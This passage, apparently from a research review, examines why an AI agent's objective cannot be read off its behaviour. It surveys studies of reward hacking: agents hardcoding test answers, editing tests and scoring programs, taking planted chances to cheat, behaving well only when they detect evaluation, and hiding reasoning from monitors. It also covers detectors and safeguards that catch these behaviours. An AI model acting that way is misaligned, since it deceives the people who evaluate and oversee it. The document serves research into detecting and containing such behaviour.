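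### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) developed methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described the main obstacle, which is that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every behaviour then scores equally well.

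Other members of the set are less trivial. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, they add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points for finishing a program, and the potential is 5 when a draft exists and 0 at the start and the end. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 5 points when it produces a draft and loses 5 when it moves on. Every route to a finished program still earns 10, so the agent should behave exactly as if drafts earned nothing. Without the 5-point charge, it could profit from producing one draft after another, like the simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this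 is the only kind of change that is certain to preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

Watching the agent learn may not help either. Some learning methods start with estimates of each action's value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that lacks them but starts with suitably different estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, an observer could not tell the two agents apart by their behaviour.

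This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an observer doesn't need the exact reward if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to their question. Someone who only wants to predict the coding agent's next action doesn't need to know whether its reward mentions drafts. The ambiguity matters when two rewards favour the same behaviour in the observed conditions but different behaviour in new ones, as "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" did once the partner changed.

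The obvious remedy is to observe the agent under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose somewhat at random but favour better actions. They showed that observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about its objective. Randomness helps because how often an agent chooses an inferior action shows how much worse it considers that action.

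This remedy depends on knowing how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p that turns any reward into behaviour. An observer who sees only the behaviour, p(R), and doesn't know p can't rule out any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always act in the same way.

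Preferring simple explanations does not rule these out, because an explanation in which the agent wants nothing and just acts as it does is among the simplest. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is almost as simple, in which the agent has the opposite reward and a planner that chooses the worst actions for that reward. For example, a team that passes its tests may be trying to pass and planning well, or it may be trying to fail and consistently choosing the wrong actions for that goal. Testing in more environments doesn't help, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

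Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but their mathematics also applies to AI agents. Zhao and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem when they tried to distinguish reward hacking from limited ability.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals and mistakes are likely, that they didn't learn from observation. Such assumptions are reasonable for AI agents too. For example, an agent that writes a working compiler is almost certainly not trying to fail. The argument therefore rules out inferring objectives from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with background knowledge. Background knowledge helps least when two competing explanations are both plausible, such as when an agent may be trying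 to satisfy either its user or its grader.

### Collusion or high costs

An observer of several agents has to infer both each agent's objective and how the agents relate to one another. Two pricing agents that charge the same high price may be colluding, or they may be competing but have the same high costs.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, shows when market data can settle this. Suppose a market will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars. A cartel whose units cost $20 each makes the most profit by selling 40 units at $60. Competing sellers expand until the price only just covers the cost of one more unit. If that cost is 20 + Q dollars, because production gets more expensive as output grows, they too sell 40 units at $60. The two cases also match when demand rises by $20 at every quantity:

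| Price at which the market buys Q units | Cartel, cost of 20 | Competing sellers, cost of 20 + Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 − Q | 40 units at $60 | 40 units at $60 |
| 120 − Q | 50 units at $70 | 50 units at $70 |
| 80 − Q/2 | 60 units at $50 | 40 units at $60 |

In the last row, buyers have become more sensitive to price, perhaps because a substitute appeared. The market would still buy 40 units at $60, so the competing sellers change nothing. The cartel cuts its price because a lower price now attracts many more buyers. Bresnahan argues that such changes, which rotate the demand curve instead of shifting it, reveal whether sellers have market power.

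Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, proved that, apart from one special case, collusion and costs cannot be told apart if and only if the known influences on demand change only its slope or only its level. Their proof assumes that the observer already knows the demand curve and that nothing unmeasured affects the market, which are strong assumptions for real data.

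*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows the same confusion with learning programs. It proposes an audit that estimates a seller's *regret*, how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. Low regret suggests the seller is responding to the market as a competitor would. The paper simulates two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where buyers value the products at up to 1. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome.

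At the first seller's true cost, its regret was about 0.012. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3, the estimated regret fell to about 0.003. An auditor using a threshold of 0.006 would therefore catch the seller if they knew its true cost, but clear it if they thought a cost of 0.3 was possible. The seller's owner knows the true cost, so they don't have this problem. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in a given industry, which would give auditors an assumption about costs that they can't get from the price data.

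Cooperative behaviour can also fit many different objectives. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, or each can settle for a hare. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) considers an observer who sees both hunt the stag. The observer learns only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hares while the other hunts the stag. This involves just four of the game's eight payoffs, which comprise two for each combination of choices. It doesn't show what either hunter would do if the other gave up on the stag, which a designer would want to know before replacing one of the agents. As with single agents, observing agents that sometimes make inferior choices narrows the possibilities.

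### Tests that a wrong objective can pass

A designer can do more than watch. Tests put the agent in situations the designer chooses, including ones that should expose a wrong objective. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what any such programme can establish, under three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
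- The objectives the agent might have include some that make its behaviour depend on signs that it is being tested.
- At least two of the possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every interaction the test can observe, and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The test therefore cannot distinguish those two objectives. The probability of any given record of the test depends on what the evaluator does and how the agent responds. The evaluator follows the same procedure in both cases, and by the third assumption the agent responds in the same way. Each record is thus as likely under one objective as under the other, and repeating the test doesn't help.

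The conclusion rests almost entirely on the third assumption. If two objectives match on everything a test can observe, the test almost by definition can't separate them. The second assumption matters because it makes the third more plausible. An agent that can recognise tests can behave well only during them. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the safe route, but in real use they are present only half the time. An agent that always avoids lava passes the test. So does one that depends on the guardrails and blunders without them, or one that takes risky shortcuts whenever it sees few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was less explicit.

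Behaviour can fail to reveal a wrong objective even when the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Codex's lookup table behaved almost like a perfect compiler on the visible tests because it contained answers for those programs and no others.

Making tests resemble real use reduces the problem, and Santos-Grueiro calculates by how much. Let I be the information that an agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units. The probability of any particular kind of action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

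√(2I)

If the agent can't distinguish tests from real use at all, I is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both. But to guarantee that its behaviour differs by at most one percentage point, I has to be below 0.00005, about 1/14,000 of the information needed to recognise tests with certainty. The agent's observations include the task itself, so test tasks that differ noticeably from real ones can push I above this limit even if nothing else reveals the test.

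A test is less likely to reveal a wrong objective when the same person wrote both. Suppose a designer has a 20% chance of overlooking some requirement. If someone else writes the test and independently has the same chance, the objective and the test both omit the requirement only 4% of the time. If the designer writes both, that rises to nearly 20%, because a person who didn't think of a requirement when writing the objective will probably miss it again when writing the test. With Carlini's compiler, a different group of researchers found what the tests had left out. The same problem arises when a lead agent writes a ticket and then checks the work against it.

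The main objection to Santos-Grueiro's argument is that it applies equally to aircraft and medicines, which people certify even though any finite set of observations fits many theories. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests are useful and objects only to treating them as proof of what an agent will do in every situation. A designer can also settle for knowing less than the agent's exact objective. If the tests are a random sample of real tasks and the agent behaves the same way in both, an objective that often leads to bad results will soon produce one during testing. Testing would then miss only objectives that rarely lead to bad results, which may be good enough for a single agent.

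### Rare failures in large numbers

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the trials rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. They do not rule out 0.1% itself. If 1,000 agents each do one such task at that rate, the chance of at least one failure is

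1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Chance of a failure among 1,000 agents at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A single failure among 1,000 agents may not matter unless other agents copy it, as they did in several experiments. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, one agent in 1,000 fails on average. If the first failure always spread to half the group, the average would be more than 300. This is one reason to agree with *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, since those cases show what the failures look like and so whether they could spread.

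Copies of one model may not fail independently. If they share a flaw, the same unusual situation can trigger it in all of them at once. Compare 1,000 agents whose failures are unrelated with 1,000 that always fail together, when each agent has the same 0.1% chance of failing:

| | Unrelated failures | Shared failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
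| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

Shared failures are rarer than independent ones but far larger. Which is worse depends on the harm. A thousand small errors in unrelated documents may do no more damage together than separately, but a thousand agents that all withdraw money or overload a server at the same moment can do much more. Shared flaws also weaken checks by other agents. If an agent produces a bad result 0.1% of the time and an independent reviewer misses 0.1% of bad results, only one case in a million gets through. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent, with the same blind spot, would miss the same faults. Real groups probably fall between these two cases, since copies with different instructions and histories see different situations.

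The 3,000 test trials may not be independent either. Suppose the agent attempted 30 tasks 100 times each, and whether it fails depends on the task and not on luck. The trials then amount to only 30 observations, and the agent could still fail on nearly 10% of all tasks.

However, a clean record sets only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be much lower. If an agent with no failures in 3,000 trials has a true rate of one in a million, 1,000 such agents have only a 0.1% chance of any failure. Testers can also do better than random sampling by searching for the situations most likely to cause trouble. Shared flaws help here, because a flaw found in one copy is present in all of them. The calculation is mainly a reason not to rely on ordinary trials alone to show that a very large group is safe.

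### Agents that pass alone

Testing each agent separately can miss a wrong objective in the group. Such tests normally hold the rest of the world fixed, including the other agents, but in use each agent's behaviour depends on what the others do. There are also too many combinations of agents to test them all. A group of 256 agents contains 32,640 pairs and more than 2.7 million groups of three. The order in which agents act can also matter. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Bajaj and colleagues in which changing the order substantially altered a group's decisions, although the models and prompts stayed the same.

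Separate safety checks can all be correct and still miss a danger that arises when errors combine. *CAGE* (2026) proves this for a single agent that relies on tools whose answers may be wrong in two ways. Suppose an agent may pay up to $100 to an established supplier but only $90 to a new one. Its tools report an established supplier and a bill of $85. One check allows for an error of up to $8 in the bill, and the payment passes because even $93 is under $100. Another check allows for a mistake about the supplier, and the payment passes because $85 is under $90. If both errors occur, the agent could pay $93 to a new supplier and break the rule. Tests of single agents have the same gap, since each examines only what happens when one agent departs from the expected behaviour while the others keep to it. The two Amazon pricing bots would both have passed such tests.

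But counting pairs exaggerates the difficulty. If the 256 agents are copies that fill five roles, there are only 15 kinds of pair, including pairs in the same role. Limiting who can communicate also reduces the number of pairs. In Vaid's networks, each agent saw the work of only six neighbours, so at most 1,536 pairs had direct contact. These reductions shrink as the agents accumulate different notes and conversations, because two copies in the same role may no longer behave alike.

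A designer can also test the group as a whole, without listing the pairs. As with single agents, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would rule out failure rates above 0.1%. The obstacle is cost, since Carlini's team of 16 agents cost almost $20,000 for one project, and 3,000 such runs would cost nearly $60 million. The result would also no longer apply if the designer replaced the model or added new agents, or if the group met other companies' agents.

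### What the arguments leave open

All four arguments concern evidence from behaviour. Designers of AI agents can often get other kinds of evidence, which they can't get about people or a competitor's business.

**Evidence from inside models.** Two objectives that produce the same behaviour may still leave different traces in a model's internal activity. Santos-Grueiro considers this a possible way to tell them apart, but notes that nobody has established how to distinguish a feature that reflects a lasting commitment from one that reflects a shallow rule or applies only during tests. The ambiguous readings from Vaid's probe illustrate the difficulty. Agents' written reasoning, which the Hugging Face investigators could read, is easier to interpret. But that reasoning is also model output, and Baker and colleagues, cited by Großmann, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning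 can encourage it to hide what it is doing.

Developers know the reward because they wrote it, but they don't know which objective the agent learned from it. Training records can narrow this down by showing which behaviours earned reward. Experiments can separate objectives that would otherwise look the same, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing what copies of a model believed about their grader. Knowing the training data can also show developers when to distrust a test. Großmann cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

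Formal verification can prove that a property holds in infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing can do. It works best for narrow properties that don't mention the agent's objective, such as "no payment leaves the account without the user's approval". A designer can enforce such a rule in the software around the agent and prove that the software works, whatever objective the agent pursues.

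Broader properties are harder to check. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, shows that deciding whether a simple neural network always satisfies a non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method. The paper also shows that for systems able to run any program, no procedure can always decide whether such a property holds. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that such barriers remain even if designers tolerate a small rate of error, and says that five lines of proof together make an "airtight case" that alignment is impossible. That conclusion goes too far, because these results show that no method works efficiently, or at all, on every possible system, while a designer needs a method that works on one system and can build that system to be easy to check.

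Proofs also depend on their premises. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked guarantees for systems built on language models, including one on how much small edits to a text can change the model's numerical representation of it. The proof is sound, but the condition it requires held for only 20 to 30% of short adversarial questions, compared with at least 98% of long paragraphs. A proof can also establish the wrong thing, as the DeepMind agents' false proofs did.

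Assumptions can narrow the set of objectives that would explain an agent's behaviour. An observer who knows a seller's costs can often recognise collusion, and one who assumes that an agent is competent can rule out the explanation that it is pursuing the opposite objective and failing. The conclusion depends on the assumption being true, so the assumption should be one that people can check separately. They can check a seller's costs in its accounts, but it is much harder to confirm that an agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test.

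### Is alignment unsolvable?

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann combines several of these arguments to make the case that *alignment*, the goal of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values, cannot be solved once and for all. The paper's three claims are that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it even for a fixed target, and that aligned systems could still harm society through their interactions.

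As part of the first claim, Großmann objects to the rule that an intended objective rules out whatever the designer would reject on seeing the consequences. Großmann argues that almost any harmful result can be called unintended afterwards, so a charge of misalignment can't be tested. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the rule would make the system misaligned in retrospect, although it did exactly what people wanted at the time.

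This is a good reason to limit the rule to consequences that people could have foreseen when they set the objective. The limit excludes the Transformer but not the compiler, because any compiler engineer in 2026 could have said that a compiler should reject invalid programs. Großmann makes other points about the target, such as that values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may change them. These points are stronger for "human values" than for the software and office tasks in most experiments on agent teams.

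The title states the second claim more strongly than the argument supports. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results don't make every system hard to verify. The arguments about finite tests and verification support the weaker claim that nobody can give a general guarantee of safety for a complex system in open-ended use. A system without such a guarantee may still be safe.

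To close that gap, Großmann argues that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. This is true of every widely used technology, and whether the total is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. The argument is much stronger when combined with Großmann's point that one failure can spread to many systems, because the damage can then grow much faster than the number of original failures. How strongly the argument applies to a particular group of agents therefore depends on how easily failures spread within it, which experiments can measure.

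The third claim rests on the idea that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents need not be an aligned group. This is correct as a denial of a general rule, since a single counterexample is enough. The experimental support is weaker. Großmann relies partly on Shen and colleagues' comparison of single agents with teams, and acknowledges that none of the cited studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Some narrower properties carry over from the parts to the whole. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* includes a theorem that combines guarantees about separate components into a limit on the whole pipeline's errors. Designers can therefore try to build groups from parts whose guarantees combine, though nobody has shown how to do this for something as broad as good conduct.

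Großmann recommends continuous monitoring, clear responsibility for what agents do, and institutions that can respond quickly, instead of certifying a system once. Like testing, monitoring relies heavily on finite observations of behaviour, so it can't prove that an objective is right. But it covers real use, including combinations of agents that nobody thought to test, and it can catch failures before they spread far.

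## What tests, reviewers and reports catch in practice

The kind of monitoring Großmann recommends depends on methods for finding failures. Researchers have measured several of these methods, mostly on programming tasks, and their value depends on which of three things the designer needs to do. *Catching* an exploit means recognising that work met the specified objective without doing the intended task. *Repairing* the objective means changing R so that the exploit no longer scores well. *Containing* the exploit means stopping other agents from reusing it. A group can do one of these without the others. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's run caught the false proofs, but nobody fixed the grader or removed the proofs from the library. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the cheats stayed where other agents could copy them.

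### Held-out tests and AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads finished work and decides whether it is legitimate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such judges with held-out tests on 154 hard problems from programming contests. The researchers ran three commercial coding agents, which were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, most of its tests and the script that ran them, and could edit anything there. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They counted an agent as reward hacking if it wrote the answers to particular tests into its program or altered the tests to make them easier. People reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

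Nine of the problems had faulty tests. Some of these tests accepted only one of several correct answers, and others broke the problem's own rules. By the published rates, these nine problems produced nine of the 14 cases of reward hacking.

Held-out tests were poor at detecting reward hacking on the other 145 problems. Nine programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, which is the pattern this method flags. Four of them were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, three used rough shortcuts, and two were reward hacking. The method missed three other cases of reward hacking. In two, the program also failed some visible tests, so it looked like an ordinary failure. In the third, Gemini had edited the test script but submitted a correct program. Three more of Claude's shortcuts passed all the held-out tests.

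The held-out tests were a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones. They can expose a program that has memorised particular answers, but not a fault that no test in the pool checks for. For example, Carlini's compiler passed its entire standard suite, so holding back part of that suite would have revealed nothing.

The judges, which read the problem and the submitted program, did better. On the Codex and Claude submissions to the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases, and two older models made no known errors. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests add little. But the published rates imply only four cases of reward hacking among those submissions. People only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged, so the judges may have missed other cases.

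On the nine faulty problems, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms. It had not seen the tests, so an agent that deliberately matched a wrong expected answer could look like one that had made an honest mistake. The judges were therefore least reliable on the problems where agents hacked most.

Accuracy also falls on more varied material. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tests judges on 517 human-verified records of coding work that cover 54 kinds of reward hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several. Hacks that only make sense in the context of the task were harder to detect than those visible in the code's form. Comparison should suit teams of agents, which produce many similar records, but it may help less after an exploit has spread, because the mix of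 honest and hacked records affected the results.

### Visible scores and hidden scores

A designer can also score the work twice, once with the measure the agent optimises and once with a hidden measure closer to U. Zhao and colleagues did this in an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. For 100 steps, their agents edited a program, ran it and built on the versions that scored best. In 43 tasks they had to speed up *kernels*, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Ten other tasks, such as scheduling and packing, used a few visible test cases and a larger hidden set.

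The study counts an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the others, across Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. On the kernel tasks, the agents improved the visible score more often than the hidden one, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

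These rates probably overstate cheating. If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed without cheating shortens training by only 1%, which measurement error could hide. The rule also counts a kernel as cheating if it fails in the larger program for any reason. The comparison is a good way to show that a visible gain is worthless, but it doesn't show why.

The researchers also had agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking, either after randomly chosen steps or whenever they reached a new best score:

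| When the agent reviewed its work | Reward hacking, kernel tasks | Reward hacking, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this pattern, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The reviews also left the visible score unchanged, so the agents still had a reason to exploit it.

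Using separate scores for different purposes looks more promising. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrites the software around a model, using one signal to select each rewrite and another for the agents to optimise while they work. Later generations hacked less on kernel tasks, which played no part in the selection, although the experiment can't show which rewrites caused the decline. The scores have to stay separate, because a hidden score becomes part of R if designers use it to choose between agents.

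### Planted opportunities to cheat

Some benchmarks plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it. This makes cheating easier to catch, because the researchers know where to look. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents this way in most of its ten categories of work, from mathematics to business documents. In one task, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing the pointer is acceptable, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

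Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%, but rates varied widely by type of task. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and in every business assignment. The software that runs the model also affected the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

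Most of the prompts imply that the agent should work honestly, for example by describing a job interview, without listing what it mustn't do. Adding one sentence changed the rates considerably for some agents:

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With a reminder to do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
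| With "Don't cheat!" added | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

Much of the problem with GPT-6 Astra therefore came from what the instructions omitted, and a designer could easily fix that part by adding a reminder. The same reminder made little difference for Gemini.

Several of the tasks can't be completed honestly, although the agents don't know this. The photograph checker uses a random location, and the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces. High rates therefore show what agents do when honest work keeps failing, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and are weaker evidence of what they do in ordinary work. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. They also use language models to label much of the behaviour, and give no error rates for these labels.

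### Agents that alter the scorer

An agent that can edit its own scoring program has a more direct exploit. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and recognising sentiment in text. The agents could edit the scoring program, among other files. The benchmark logged every edit and every file the training program opened, and compared the reported score with one from a trusted scoring program.

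The researchers first ran scripted attacks. With no protection, altering the scorer and reading the test data both worked every time. Calculating the score with an untouched copy of the scorer stopped only the first attack, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the second. With both protections, all 240 attacks failed.

Ordinary agents whose prompt asked only for a better result tried to alter the scorer in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the scorer reduced successful tampering to zero but lengthened the typical run by 25 to 31%.

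The tampering rate is weak evidence about current systems because it comes from TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, two small, old models. The benchmark raised no false alarms in its control runs, but the control agent made no edits. A better control would make legitimate changes to the code.

Locking the scorer still takes little effort, and it fully contains this kind of exploit because a changed scorer can't affect the result. But it only protects R from tampering by the agents and doesn't bring R closer to U. The DeepMind agents didn't need to change their grader because they could exploit what it failed to check.

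### Reports of broken tests

Agents that meet a faulty test often recognise the fault. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, examined whether they would report it if they had an easy way to do so. The experiment used *EvilGenie*'s nine faulty problems and eight models from five developers. Some agents had a tool for sending a report to an independent authority, some had a written policy against hardcoding answers and editing tests, and some had both. Each row covers 360 attempts:

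| What the agent had | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking altogether, and the other two, both Gemini models, accounted for all 19 remaining cases. The agents solved about as many problems as before. A one-sentence instruction against reward hacking, without the tool or the policy, reduced the rate only to 16.9%.

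The tool's effect may come partly from its instructions, which told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, rather than only from having somewhere to report. Gomez also left out six models that had rarely hacked in an initial trial, so the 23.6% figure is not typical of all models.

Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 named the actual defect. A judge that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the defect in 38.2% of the attempts where agents had the reporting tool. Counting the reports as well raised this to 48.3%.

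Reports also help designers repair the objective. If a judge rejects a program with hardcoded answers, the faulty test remains, and the next agent has the same reason to cheat. A report that the test accepts only one of several correct answers shows the designer what to change. Once the designer fixes the test, honest work passes, so later agents no longer need an exploit.

Some of what Gomez counts as hacking may have been meant to fix faulty tests. Agents edited the test files in 95 attempts, and in 70 of those they submitted a correct program. An agent that corrects a wrong test has arguably done what the designer would want, but if it doesn't report the fault, the designer doesn't learn of it and other agents still face it.

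Groups may have an advantage here, because a designer needs only one good report. Agents with both the tool and the policy reported in 26.4% of attempts. If ten agents met the same fault and each independently had that chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.736¹⁰ ≈ 95%

Copies of one model may all fail to report the same fault, so the true figure could be much lower. Somebody also has to read the report and act on it, which nobody did during DeepMind's run.

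A report can correct the agents' mistakes as well as the designer's. Gomez points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were wrong about how their grader worked. If they had reported what they believed, a person could have told them that the grader checked only the flag.

The agents in this experiment worked alone and had nothing to gain from a false report, but agents that compete can gain by falsely reporting one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies systems that remove an agent after a peer reports it, which lets a badly behaved agent get rid of honest ones. Having a language model check each report substantially reduces wrongful removals, but more reports require more checking, and an agent whose report is rejected can file another. Removing agents that file invalid reports also punishes honest mistakes. Reports about tests seem safer than reports about peers,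 because a designer can run the test to check the complaint.

### Reviewers with different information

Organisations often divide checking among people with access to different information, as when reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a team of agents that writes documents. One agent drafts the text from source material. A second, the Corroborator, checks the draft's claims against the sources. A third, the Critic, judges whether the draft is clear and does what the user asked. The software withholds the sources from the Critic, which therefore can't consult them whatever its instructions say.

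The Corroborator examined 733 documents across 474 projects and judged 52% of them to contain at least one unsupported claim. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would also produce an even split, and the study didn't compare the Corroborator's verdicts with those of independent experts. Quality scores rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 during revision. The Critic awarded those scores and the writer revised to satisfy it, so they could have risen even if the documents improved little for readers.

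In one case, a user asked for a summary of a literature review, but the source was only a search transcript with titles, authors and short extracts. The agents invented themes in the first draft and asked for clarification in the second, and the Corroborator rejected both. The third draft just listed the papers and scored 28. In the fourth, the agents refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. It scored 85, the pass mark. Nobody had told the agents to refuse. The refusal worked much like one of Gomez's reports, because it showed the user that the request itself needed changing.

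The agents had access to theories of organisational design, which Waites acknowledges may have influenced the refusal, although an earlier case without such material went similarly. The study did not compare the system with a single agent or with reviewers who all see the sources. It used one family of models under constant human supervision, and the system drafted the paper about itself. The design is worth testing, but the study doesn't show that separating the reviewers improved the results. Giving reviewers different information also can't correct a reasoning mistake that all copies of a model share.

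### When catching is enough to contain

Most of these measurements come from single agents, so they don't show how well a given catch rate would protect a group. The earlier formula, in which an exploit spreads through a shared library if kθ/s is above 1, gives a rough idea. If a judge catches a share c of exploits and the system keeps those out of the library, the ratio becomes

(1 − c) · kθ / s

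The table uses the earlier values for the number of submissions each agent sees (k = 5) and the chance that it copies an exploit (θ = 0.1), with GPT-5.2's two detection rates:

| Chance that honest work passes (s) | No judge | Judge catches 45% | Judge catches 63% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1% (faulty test) | 50 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| 80% (after repair) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

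Even a mediocre judge could stop an exploit from spreading when a task is hard but its test is sound. If the test is faulty, the judge would have to catch more than 98% of exploits, whereas repairing the test would stop the spread without a judge.

The estimate is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the system removes what the judge rejects, which Vaid's system didn't do. It also assumes that the judge has an independent chance of catching each copy of an exploit. A judge that misses an exploit once will probably miss it again, so the library could gradually fill with exploits the judge can't recognise.

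Open-ended work is even harder to check because it has no known right answer. Gomez could compare each report with a list of confirmed defects, and Gabor and colleagues could check whether a program solved a contest problem. Business proposals have no comparable standard, and Shen and colleagues' automated grader agreed only moderately with the people who rated the same proposals. Nobody can yet measure what share of exploits a judge misses in such work, because that would require a better judge.
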